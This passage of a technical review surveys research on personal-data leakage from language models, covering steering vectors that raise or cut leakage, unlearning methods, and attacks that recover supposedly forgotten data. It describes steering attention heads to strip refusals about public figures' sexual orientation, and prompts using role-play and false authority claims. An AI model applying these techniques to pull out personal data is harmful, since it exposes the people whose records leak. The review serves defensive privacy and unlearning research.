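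This does not test PrivacyScalpel directly, because Lee and colleagues changed one feature at a time, whereas PrivacyScalpel can change a thousand, and they measured probabilities instead of trying to extract data. In a follow-up experiment, they found clear signs of memorisation for email addresses but hardly any for phone numbers and patient IDs, so some of the 36 cases may have had little to suppress. Still, their results show that a fall in leakage does not by itself prove that a defence has found the features responsible. Similarly, disabling random neurons achieved about half of DEPN's benefit.

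The reason leakage falls matters, because a defence that works by general disruption has to disrupt the model a lot, and there is little reason to expect it to work equally well on untested prompts.

### UniLeak: a direction that increases leakage

Randomly disturbing a model's activations can stop it from outputting an address, but is unlikely to make it output more addresses. So a direction that increases leakage is better evidence of some internal signal for producing PII than one that reduces it. Marchyok and colleagues used a method called UniLeak to search for directions that increase leakage.

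In UniLeak, the attacker has the model's weights but no training data or real PII. They first use the model to generate 200,000 texts. Software then marks everything in these texts that looks like an email address, phone number or name, whether real or invented. Gradient optimisation finds vectors that make the marked tokens more probable. UniLeak adds these vectors to the residual stream at the first token only, because adding them at every token turned the output into gibberish.

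They had first tried contrasting activations. For each of 400 items of PII in the model's own output, they compared activations from the contexts where the model was most and least confident of the item. Steering along the difference changed most probabilities very little, and nearly half moved in the wrong direction. Each direction came from a single pair of texts, so the result doesn't contradict PrivacyScalpel, which averages over thousands. It may also be easier to suppress PII than to elicit it.

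UniLeak can be added to existing extraction attacks. Marchyok and colleagues combined it with ordinary sampling from an empty prompt and with the optimised prompts from Private Investigator, and generated 200,000 texts of 256 tokens with each method. The table shows how many different items from the Enron training data appeared in some of the tests.

| Model and data | Ordinary sampling | With UniLeak | Optimised prompts | With UniLeak |
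|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M, email addresses | 2,428 | 2,442 | 2,363 | 2,152 |
| Phi-2, email addresses | 4,841 | 6,542 | 6,666 | 6,817 |
| Phi-2, phone numbers | 2,299 | 3,506 | 2,849 | 3,953 |
| Llama-3-8B, email addresses | 7,944 | 4,472 | 11,140 | 12,186 |
| Llama-3-8B, names | 27,227 | 33,857 | 38,411 | 51,810 |

UniLeak increased extraction in 27 of 36 comparisons across all models and both datasets. The largest gain was 13,399 additional names from Llama-3-8B. It sometimes reduced extraction instead. With ordinary sampling, it lowered the number of email addresses extracted from Llama-3-8B by 44%.

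These comparisons somewhat favour UniLeak, because it uses another 200,000 texts to learn the direction. An attacker without UniLeak could have used those texts for extraction. The gain of 14 addresses on GPT-Neo could easily come from sampling more texts. The 53% gain in phone numbers on Phi-2 is harder to explain that way, since Keum and colleagues got only about 60% more addresses from GPT-Neo with five times as many texts.

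The direction seems to represent a tendency to write PII rather than any particular person's data. It makes the model more likely to write addresses, and the weights determine which ones. Marchyok and colleagues varied the share of real PII in the texts used to learn the direction and found no consistent effect on extraction. In one test, the best result came when only 25% of the items were real.

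### Subtracting the same direction

If adding a vector increases leakage, subtracting it might reduce leakage. Marchyok and colleagues tested this defence on GPT-Neo 125M, again with 200,000 texts per method. Their second dataset, TREC, contains emails between members of the World Wide Web Consortium.

| Data and attack | TREC, before → after | Enron, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, ordinary sampling | 716 → 677 | 2,428 → 2,174 |
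| Email addresses, optimised prompts | 741 → 627 | 2,363 → 0 |
| Phone numbers, ordinary sampling | 135 → 124 | 1,957 → 1,767 |
| Phone numbers, optimised prompts | 137 → 45 | 2,040 → 0 |
| Names, ordinary sampling | 4,017 → 3,090 | 21,651 → 18,089 |
| Names, optimised prompts | 4,399 → 1,951 | 21,884 → 366 |

In the three most impressive results, all for optimised prompts on Enron, the model's output collapsed into meaningless text, so they don't count as protection. Marchyok and colleagues report that in the other nine cases quality held up and the defence cut extraction by a factor of 1.08 to 5. Their table gives a lower range, from 1.06 for TREC email addresses with ordinary sampling to 3.0 for TREC phone numbers with optimised prompts.

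Under ordinary sampling, between 77% and 95% of the items still leaked. On the Enron model, this defence would have kept 254 email addresses from leaking, but 2,174 would still have leaked. Fine-tuning the same model with differential privacy reduced the number leaked to 91 but made the text considerably worse.

PrivacyScalpel might do better under the same attack, because it intervenes at every token instead of only the first, and Marchyok and colleagues do not report trying stronger subtraction. But their test is much closer to what a determined attacker would do than using four templates per name, and most of the data still leaked. APNEAP, which adds a steering vector in selected neurons, also did poorly when Hughes and colleagues sampled freely from the model.

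### Steering that brings information out

Other researchers have used steering to get past privacy protections that developers had trained into a model. In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models about the sexual orientation of 863 public figures whose orientation was publicly known. Without steering, the models answered for between 1.5% and 84% of these people, depending on the model. Probes on the models' attention heads could predict with reasonable accuracy, from the question alone, whether a model would refuse. Steering those heads made three models answer for about 80% to 96% of the people they had not answered for before, who numbered 264 to 769 depending on the model.

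These rates count a person if the model answered at least once across 66 combinations of settings, so the rate for any single combination would be lower. They are also better evidence that refusals are easy to remove than that the answers came from memory. Another model judged at least one answer to be factual for 69% to 90% of the people counted. But sexual orientation has only a few common values, so a model that guesses repeatedly will often be right. Nakka, Jiang and colleagues checked answers by hand only until they had ten confirmed cases per model. Some of those answers also named the person's partner, which is much harder to guess.

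Steering can also recover knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove, at least when the subject is broad. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, tested a Llama-2 model that other researchers had made to unlearn the Harry Potter books. For each of 62 questions, they compared the model's activations on the original with its activations on versions with the names and places replaced. They used the difference as a direction for the missing subject and added it to the activations while the model generated the first token of its answer.

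They sampled 2,000 answers per question and used the most frequent words to pick out the correct ones. This method scored 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The same method failed on narrower facts, which are more like PII. Correct answers stayed as frequent or became less frequent on almost all of 40 questions about two invented authors. For single facts that ROME had overwritten, steering made the false answer less likely but did not bring back the true one. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a model has many paths to facts about Harry Potter and very few to one author's birthplace. It probably also has few paths to a phone number that appeared in a handful of emails. This is mildly reassuring for the people concerned, but one failed attack does not show that the information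 is gone.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of attack on five unlearning methods and three models. Only one method, which trains the model in reverse on the forget set, consistently reduced recovery by steering to close to chance. The unlearned topics were Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, so it remains unclear how well steering recovers facts about private individuals.

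### What the defence gives away

An attacker who holds the original weights can simply leave out a steering defence. The operator could try to prevent this by building the vector into the weights before release. Marchyok and colleagues changed a single token's embedding, the vector with which the residual stream starts, to try to make GPT-Neo leak more, and extraction rose in 7 of 12 tests. A similar change designed to reduce leakage might help a little, but the attacker could look for a new steering direction in the altered model. Finding a direction for one layer usually took less than an hour on a single graphics processor for models with several billion parameters.

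An attacker who has the defender's vector might not even need that hour. UniLeak reduces leakage by subtracting a vector, and adding the same vector increases leakage, so publishing the defence also publishes an attack. The attacker may gain little from it, however. For Enron email addresses on GPT-Neo under ordinary sampling, subtracting the vector cut the number of leaked addresses by 254, while adding it raised the number by only 14.

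Frikha and colleagues do not report what happens when someone reverses PrivacyScalpel's vectors. If the vectors work by isolating the model's tendency to write addresses, reversing them should increase leakage. If they work by disrupting the model, reversing them would probably just disrupt it again, as happened in the experiments with random features and book openings. A vector that isolates the cause of leakage more precisely is therefore also more useful to an attacker who can read activations.

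An attacker with only black-box access can't change the steering vector, so has to look for prompts that extract the data despite it. There seems to be no published test of a steering defence for memorised PII against such an attacker. PrivacyScalpel used the same four templates with and without the defence. Marchyok and colleagues reused Private Investigator's prompts unchanged and did not optimise new ones against the steered model.

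Such a test is feasible, because researchers have run one for a different problem. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering to stop AI agents from obeying malicious instructions hidden in the documents they read. It was tested against an attacker who revised the instructions over six rounds in response to the defence. These revisions raised the attacker's success rate only from 14.7% to 17.5%. Most of the successful attacks had already worked before any revision. The paper attributes some of the remaining weakness to false data, such as an extra item on a bill, which the agent accepted as genuine.

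## Unlearning and the difference between hiding and removing

Unlike steering, unlearning aims to remove memorised data from the weights instead of just hiding it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a thought experiment. Take a fact that nobody can guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Suppose the true answer had been 1949, and a developer had trained a model on it and then made the model unlearn it. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably from those of a model that had learned and unlearned 1948. In symbols:

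I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about one quantity from another. If the weights still depend on the answer after unlearning, someone may find a way to extract it, even if the model never outputs it.

Not every kind of unlearning aims this high. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, distinguish three goals:

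- *Exact unlearning* produces a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set. The obvious way to do this is to retrain from scratch.
- *Approximate unlearning* reduces the influence of the forget set statistically, under a definition similar to differential privacy. Methods that guarantee this usually require a developer to plan for deletion before training.
- *Heuristic unlearning* makes the model stop producing the content, much as safety training makes a model refuse harmful requests.

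The methods that developers use on trained language models do not guarantee removal, so only testing can show whether they remove data or merely suppress it.

### Three training objectives

*Gradient ascent* is the name for running training in reverse. It lowers the probability p that the model gives to a text by minimising

loss = average of log p over the forget set

This loss has no lower limit, and the updates to the weights do not shrink once p is close to zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model's general abilities soon collapse and it starts to write gibberish. A common variant, GradDiff, adds ordinary training on text the developer wants to keep.

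*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy, compares p with p₀, the probability that the model gave the text before unlearning:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The constant β controls how quickly the push weakens as p falls. With β = 0.5, NPO initially pushes as hard as gradient ascent, but the push falls to 18% of that strength when the text has 1% of its original probability, and to 0.2% when it has one millionth. Training therefore slows down on text the model is already unlikely to produce.

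Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on all the authors and then tries to make it forget some of them. Earlier methods struggled to forget 10% of the data, while versions of NPO gave reasonable results even when forgetting 50%.

*Representation misdirection* (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its output. It changes the weights so that text from the forget set produces meaningless activations at a chosen layer:

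loss = ‖h − c·u‖²

Here h is the activation vector at that layer, u is a random direction, and c sets its length. A second term keeps the activations for other text close to their original values.

Gradient ascent and NPO make particular texts less probable, and RMU scrambles activations at one layer. None of these objectives compares the result with a model retrained without the private data. A developer could therefore minimise any of these losses and still leave the facts in the weights, where another prompt could extract them.

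### A rare first token

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, which can miss a secret that sampling reveals. To see how this happens, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, asked an unlearned model 500 times what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland. The model should have forgotten the answer, £45.50. After a pound sign, it gave the correct next digit a probability of only about 18%, but further into the price the probability of the correct next token rose to 64% and then 86%. Unlearning had made the model unlikely to start the answer but had done much less to stop it from finishing.

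These probabilities are averages from only two leaking outputs. If those were the only leaks among the 500 outputs, the leak rate was 0.4%, and an attacker would have a 50% chance of getting the price within about 173 samples.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, introduced the first formal framework for testing the whole distribution of outputs. For each question, a tester draws n outputs, counts how many leak, and calculates an upper limit on the probability that the next one will. If none leaks, the limit at 95% confidence is

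1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 1,024 outputs, the limit is 0.29%, so an attacker who draws another 1,024 could still have up to a 95% chance of success.

They applied the framework to the same unlearned Harry Potter model that Seyitoğlu and colleagues steered. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten the answers. With sampling, the upper limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. Some of the sampled answers were correct, although the upper limit depends partly on the number of samples and is not a measured leak rate. On a TOFU question, pairs of methods with identical greedy scores had very different distributions of sampled answers.

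Scholten and colleagues proposed a defence that makes a model's answers to forget-set questions less varied, so that sampling reveals little more than greedy decoding. This could protect against an attacker who asks the same question repeatedly. They acknowledge that their framework tests only fixed prompts, so it doesn't measure what happens when an attacker rewords the question.

### The most revealing of k outputs

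Scholten and colleagues' limits describe a single output, whereas an attacker can draw many and keep the best. *Leak@k* measures what this attacker gets. Each output receives a score S from 0 (no leak) to 1 (a full leak), and

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)

If the score can only be 0 or 1, leak@k is the chance that at least one of k outputs leaks. Testers can use any scoring method, such as a classifier that checks whether an output implies the true answer.

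One could estimate leak@k by drawing k outputs and taking the highest score. This is correct on average but noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw a larger number, n, and average the highest score over every possible group of k. Suppose four outputs score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. There are six possible pairs:

- One pair has a highest score of 0.2.
- Two pairs have a highest score of 0.5.
- Three pairs have a highest score of 1.

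The estimate is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 0.70, compared with an average score of 0.425 for a single output.

With hundreds of outputs, listing every group would take too long, but a formula gives the same result. If c of the n outputs leak and the rest do not,

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. If 2 of 200 outputs leak, leak@64 is about 54%. For graded scores, one sorts them from lowest to highest and applies the formula to each step up from one score to the next.

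Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 outputs per question. When they repeated one evaluation 25 times, the standard deviation was at most 0.7 percentage points. They also fitted a curve to the growth of leakage with k:

leak@k = 1 − (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ)

A larger γ means leakage grows faster. For NPO on TOFU, leak@1 was 20.6% and γ was 0.223, so each doubling of the number of outputs, k, exposes about 14% of the answers that have not yet leaked. The curve predicts 73% at 128 outputs, close to the measured 74.5%, and about 90% at 10,000. If every question had the same 20.6% chance of leaking per output, 20 outputs would already expose 99% of the answers. The slower growth means some answers leak easily and others hardly ever do.

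### Results, and what a retrained model can guess

The TOFU test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 400 questions about the 20 authors the model was supposed to forget. The table gives leak@k with plain sampling. The last column shows how often the model correctly answered questions about authors it was supposed to remember.

| Model | 1 output | 16 outputs | 128 outputs | Retained authors |
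|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% | 36.9% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| NPO with less varied answers | 24.6% | 58.9% | 76.4% | 37.7% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% | 37.7% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
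| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

The retrained model had never seen the 20 authors, yet its 128 outputs per question included the right answer 62.2% of the time. It must have been guessing, which is easy when the question is about an author's genre or field of study. Most of NPO's 74.5% may also come from guessing, so the gap of about 12 points between the two models is a better measure of what NPO failed to remove. For GradDiff, the gap is 21 points.

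BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked less than the retrained model. LoUK looked better than BLUR-NPO with one output but worse with 128, a reversal like the one between REVS and OVE-MA.

Phone numbers are much harder to guess, so nearly all leakage of them would come from the model's memory. Comparison with the retrained model would again be essential for common types of email address.

Average leakage per output hides most of the extra risk from sampling. For NPO, the average was 19.0% with greedy decoding and 20.5% with sampling, because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. Questions that did not leak under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of sampled outputs, while those that did leak under greedy decoding leaked in only 62.4%.

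Leakage also depended on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With p = 0.2, TOFU leakage barely grew with the number of outputs, even at a temperature of 1, but with p = 1 it grew quickly even at a low temperature. A provider could therefore reduce leaks by fixing a low p on its servers, but anyone who holds the weights can choose another value.

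The second benchmark, MUSE-News, uses 100 questions about BBC news articles. The score is the share of the words in the correct short answer that appear in the output. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Model | 1 output | 16 outputs | 128 outputs | Retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 38% | 87% | 97% | 32% |
| GradDiff | 22% | 63% | 93% | 21% |
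| NPO | 23% | 77% | 94% | 30% |
| SimNPO | 29% | 81% | 95% | 30% |
| BLUR-NPO | 12% | 54% | 79% | 24% |
| RULE | 15% | 50% | 68% | 20% |

Some of this is guesswork too. One of the paper's examples is a question about which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, in the most revealing of 64 outputs.

WMDP, the third benchmark, tests dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so it is less relevant to personal data. RMU leaked more as the number of outputs grew. NPO stayed at 26%, about the score from guessing among four options, but because the model had largely stopped giving useful answers. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, and without any options it often produced gibberish.

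### Training on the worst outputs

If ordinary unlearning leaves rare leaks behind, a developer can look for them and train against them. This is how RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own defence, works. On TOFU it has four steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Sample 20 answers to each question in the forget set, and five to each question the model should still answer.
3. Add the leaking answers to the forget set, and the correct answers about retained authors to the data to preserve.
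4. Train again on the enlarged sets, then return to step 2, for three rounds in total.

The process took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for ordinary unlearning. It reduced leak@128 on TOFU to 4.1%, by far the best result in the comparison, without making the model worse on the retained authors. On MUSE-News, RULE still leaked 68% at 128 outputs. It also answered fewer questions about retained articles than BLUR-NPO, the model it started from.

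The choice of test questions could explain much of this gap. On TOFU, RULE trained the model on the same 400 questions later used to test it. On MUSE-News, it used questions that GPT-4o had written from the articles, and the test used different ones. The model may therefore have learned to avoid the right answers to particular questions without losing the underlying facts. This is only a possible explanation, because the benchmarks and models also differ, but DEPN's edit had a similar weakness to reworded prompts.

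On TOFU, the same classifier selected RULE's training examples and scored its final answers, so some of the improvement could come from answers that reveal the truth in ways the classifier misses.

Generating more outputs would probably expose more. RULE's fitted curve predicts 5.5% leakage at 10,000 outputs, but this may be too low, since the curve predicts 3.0% at 128 outputs and the measured leakage there was 4.1%. If leakage kept growing as it did between 64 and 128 outputs, it would reach about 11% at 10,000, which would still be a large improvement on NPO.

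RULE's 4.1% is also far below the 62.2% of the retrained model, which was never trained on these authors but still often guesses correctly. RULE protects the answers in this test, but its model doesn't behave like one trained without the data, and an attacker might learn something from which answers the model avoids.

### New prompts against unlearned models

Other unlearning methods do badly when an attacker searches for better prompts. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested NPO, RMU and two other methods on 40 TOFU questions about two authors. A second language model wrote prompts using tactics such as role-play, false claims of authority and multiple-choice questions, and revised the prompts that failed. A judge model scored each answer by how much of the truth it revealed.

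By this measure, 72.8% to 84.3% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Several of the unlearned models had scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to a retrained model. Asking the questions in other languages produced only 2.95% leakage, so searching for effective prompts mattered much more than changing the wording alone.

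These success rates are probably too high. An answer counted as a leak if the judge scored it above 0.2, and Gupta and colleagues agreed with the judge in only seven of the ten cases they checked by hand. The attack also stopped when the judge, which had the correct answer, detected a leak, whereas a real attacker can check guesses for only some kinds of secret.

Gupta and colleagues adapted their attack from *REBEL* (2026), which had recovered 60% of the answers from a model unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO. But against GradDiff, it raised leakage only from 1.75% to 8.25%. Some unlearned models evidently resist new prompts much better than others. RULE still needs a test of this kind.

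### Attackers who hold the weights

An attacker who has the model's weights can look for a secret in its activations, even if the model never outputs it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) shows mathematically that a model can stop outputting information that remains in its residual stream. If moving the stream in some direction raises every token's score by the same amount, the token probabilities don't change. The output therefore reveals nothing about the stream's position in that direction, but an attacker can still read that position from the activations.

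Researchers looked for information left in the activations after unlearning by training a new output matrix at each layer on 80% of the forget-set questions and testing it on the other 20%. One question was about the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The model unlearned with NPO gave the wrong year, 2004, but the new matrix at a layer near the end of the same model gave the correct year, 2005. Most of the unlearning methods left more information in the activations than in the output.

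The paper's defence, PARS, trains the model to defeat these matrices. Its improvement against repeated sampling is small. On TOFU, leak@64 was 73.7% with PARS, 75.9% with NPO and 84.3% before unlearning. The introduction gives a reduction of 82.7%, which the results table does not support.

Fine-tuning is a more powerful attack. Deeb and Roger split the facts in the forget set into five parts, made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, and then fine-tuned it on four parts. They tested it on the fifth. If the facts are independent, the attacker's training can't supply the missing ones and can only undo whatever was hiding them. They compared the results with those of the original model after the same fine-tuning:

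recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

All three unlearning methods had a recovery rate of at least 88% for facts the model learned in its main training, such as the years of historical events. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. In one test, fine-tuning still recovered most of the unlearned dates even though RMU was so aggressive that accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 25%.

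Very little training may be enough to undo unlearning. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), in which RMU had reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from outside the forget set brought it back to 62.4%. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), the same researchers also raised accuracy to 64.7% by removing certain directions from the residual stream, without changing any weights.

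An attacker can sometimes undo unlearning without training the model. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits, usually to save memory, by rounding it to one of a small number of values. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.53, both round to 0.5 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) found that, after rounding to four bits, more than 99.9% of weights typically had the same value with or without unlearning. In some settings, over 80% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge came back. A user who only wants the model to fit on a laptop could therefore undo the unlearning by accident. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the inventors of NPO, discovered the effect in 2024, according to *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026).

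Newer methods resist these attacks better, though not completely. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, four-bit quantisation raised word-for-word recall of MUSE's news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100, and the score for knowledge of the articles from 19.4 to 28.8. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test and reports much lower recovery than with earlier methods on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Models unlearned with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearned TOFU answers more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but still faster than a retrained model. *BLADE* (2026) had almost no leakage on ordinary TOFU questions, but its unlearning weakened when an attacker fine-tuned the model on the forget set.

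### Does the test teach the answer?

Fine-tuning a model on the forget set shows it the answers it was supposed to forget, so even a perfectly unlearned model would learn some of them again. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, for example, the model scored 56.3 for word-for-word recall of the news articles before unlearning. After unlearning with SimNPO and brief fine-tuning on part of the forget set, it scored 78.9. It can't have recovered more than it originally had, so the fine-tuning must have taught it some of the text.

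Feng and colleagues argue that less obvious tests have the same flaw. They took Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other fictional authors rose significantly, although it had not been trained on them. The invented biographies evidently share patterns that help a model guess the answers. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered memory.

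They raise a similar objection to optimised prompts, which could in principle contain the answers themselves. Łucki and colleagues found a 100-token prompt that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 four-option questions. Recording that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits.

But a prompt that could hold the answers does not necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which could hardly have supplied the answers to hundreds of others. To support their case, Feng and colleagues showed that an optimised prompt raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They had optimised that prompt on a copy of the model trained on the test questions, so it could have transferred some answers to the ordinary model. It might also have helped the ordinary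 model use information it already contained.

Their evidence about answer formats is harder to dismiss. In one test, accuracy with an optimised prompt was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. A high multiple-choice score may therefore be weak evidence that an attacker could get the model to write out someone's address.

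The objection applies much less to leak@k, because repeating the original question adds no information. The main risk with leak@k is mistaking a guess for a memory, which comparing the results with a retrained model's can reveal. The objection applies more to the output matrices in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, since their training questions could concern the same authors or news stories as the test questions.

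Deeb and Roger addressed the problem in the experiment that, of all their tests, comes closest to real PII. They fine-tuned a model on random birth years for invented people, made it unlearn them all, and trained it again on four fifths of them. Because the birth years were random, one person's gave no clue to another's. As a check, they trained a model that had never seen any of the birth years on the same four fifths, and it got at most 31.2% of the remaining ones right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

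This time the attack mostly failed. The recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and for a method that trains the model on wrong answers, so both models did little better than one that had never seen the data. RMU's recovery rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts learned in the main training. The result is therefore more encouraging for a company that fine-tuned a model on its customers' emails than for one whose model memorised addresses from the web.

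They also tested whether their attack could find birth years that were definitely still in the model. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the data and then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Unlearning cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on other people's birth years brought it back to 83%. The attack can therefore recover such data when unlearning has only hidden it, so its failure against GradDiff is stronger evidence that GradDiff removed the data. The attack could still miss facts if each one were hidden separately in a different place.

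## Leaks that a defence itself can cause

Even when unlearning removes one person's data completely, it can cause new leaks. Retraining without that data can make someone else's data easier to extract, and anyone who kept the old model can compare it with the new one to work out what the developer removed. Strange answers about one person may also reveal that the model once held their data. A developer who checks only whether the removed records can still be extracted would miss these leaks.

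### The privacy seesaw

Wu, Dong and colleagues developed APNEAP partly because of a side effect they had found in DEPN, which they call the *privacy seesaw*. Of the 27,450 phone numbers in the Enron emails, their fine-tuned GPT-2 had memorised 93. A developer would probably know about only the worst cases, so they used the 22 numbers with an exposure above 20 bits to choose which neurons to disable. Then they measured the exposure of all the numbers again:

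| Phone numbers | Total | Exposure fell | Exposure rose | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to choose the neurons | 22 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| All memorised numbers | 93 | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Numbers not memorised | 27,357 | 22,901 | 977 | 3,479 |

A developer who tested only the 22 known numbers would not have detected the harm. Checking mean exposure would not have revealed it either, because the mean fell in all three groups.

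Using all 93 memorised numbers to choose which neurons to disable helped somewhat. None of the 93 then became more exposed, but 842 of the 27,357 other numbers did. The number of disabled neurons also mattered. When the researchers disabled only about ten, exposure rose for 36 of the 93 and fell for 25. APNEAP lowered exposure for 91 of the 93 and raised it for none, but this count excludes the other numbers, where nearly all of DEPN's increases occurred.

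A rise in exposure doesn't necessarily make a number practical to extract. The numbers that GPT-2 had not memorised had an average exposure of 8.62 bits, or roughly 25 millionth place among all ten-digit numbers. One more bit would move such a number to about 13 millionth place, where it would still be very hard to extract. The counts include rises of any size, so they don't show how many of the 977 numbers became practical to extract. The six memorised numbers are more worrying because they already ranked high. An attacker could benefit from a rise just by querying the model, without knowing that it had been edited.

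Hughes and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the circuits they found for PATCH. Across their six models, the important attention heads for any two types of PII overlapped by 54% to 96%, but the important connections between components overlapped by only 23% to 50%. Names and locations, for example, seem to pass through many of the same heads by different routes. Editing a shared head could therefore affect data that the developer did not intend to change.

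This could explain why an edit has side effects, but not why it makes other data *easier* to extract, since disabling a shared head would more likely suppress both types of PII. It also concerns attention heads and different types of PII, whereas the seesaw appeared among phone numbers after an edit to MLP neurons.

Hughes and colleagues found another side effect when they combined PATCH with differential privacy on GPT2-Large. Recall fell to about 1%, but precision rose to about 80%, compared with 39% to 61% in the undefended models. The attacker recovered far fewer real items, but each item it extracted was more likely to be real.

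### The onion effect

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that protecting one person can also expose another when a developer, instead of editing the model, removes the most vulnerable training examples and retrains.

Researchers trained 200,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small labelled photographs. They measured how well a membership inference attack could tell which photographs had been used to train a classifier. Then they removed the 5,000 most vulnerable photographs, trained new classifiers on the rest and repeated the attack.

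The original attack identified 1.5% of the training photographs at a setting that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 unseen photographs. It identified only 0.1% of the 45,000 less vulnerable ones, so one would expect about the same rate after the more vulnerable ones were removed. Instead, the new attack identified 0.6% of the same 45,000 photographs, about six times as many.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations:

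- *Chance.* Two separate sets of 100,000 classifiers agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most vulnerable photographs.
- *A smaller training set.* Removing 5,000 random photographs made almost no difference.
- *Freed capacity.* If the classifiers were using freed capacity to memorise new photographs, 5,000 unrelated and randomly labelled pictures should have filled it. Adding them did not protect the rest.

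They suggest that an unusual photograph partly hides others like it, which stand out once it is gone. They tested this on ten of the photographs that had become much more vulnerable. For each, removing just 25 carefully chosen photographs caused more than half the increase in vulnerability that removing all 5,000 had caused.

An attacker might do this on purpose, by getting chosen records deleted to expose someone else's. For ten photographs that had been almost impossible to identify, removing 25 others per photograph raised the attack's average success rate from 51% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. For this small gain, the attacker would have to know which records to target, get them deleted, and have access to the model's confidence scores. The researchers found the right records by training a huge number of classifiers on the same data.

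### The same effect with email addresses

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* looked for the onion effect in language models. The researchers inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, using each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on the result. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts from web pages, decoded greedily, and removed from the training data every address the model generated. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining data.

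The same prompts now produced addresses that had not come out before. The researchers removed these as well, and new addresses stopped appearing only after the fourth removal. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether random variation between training runs explained this, they trained five more models on the full data. The models trained after a removal revealed more new addresses in every comparison.

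However, the original model had already assigned unusually high probabilities to the newly exposed addresses. An attacker who sampled many outputs might have extracted some of them before any removal, so part of the effect may be old leaks that greedy decoding did not reveal. In either case, a developer who deletes data on request needs to test the new model for leaks of everyone's data.

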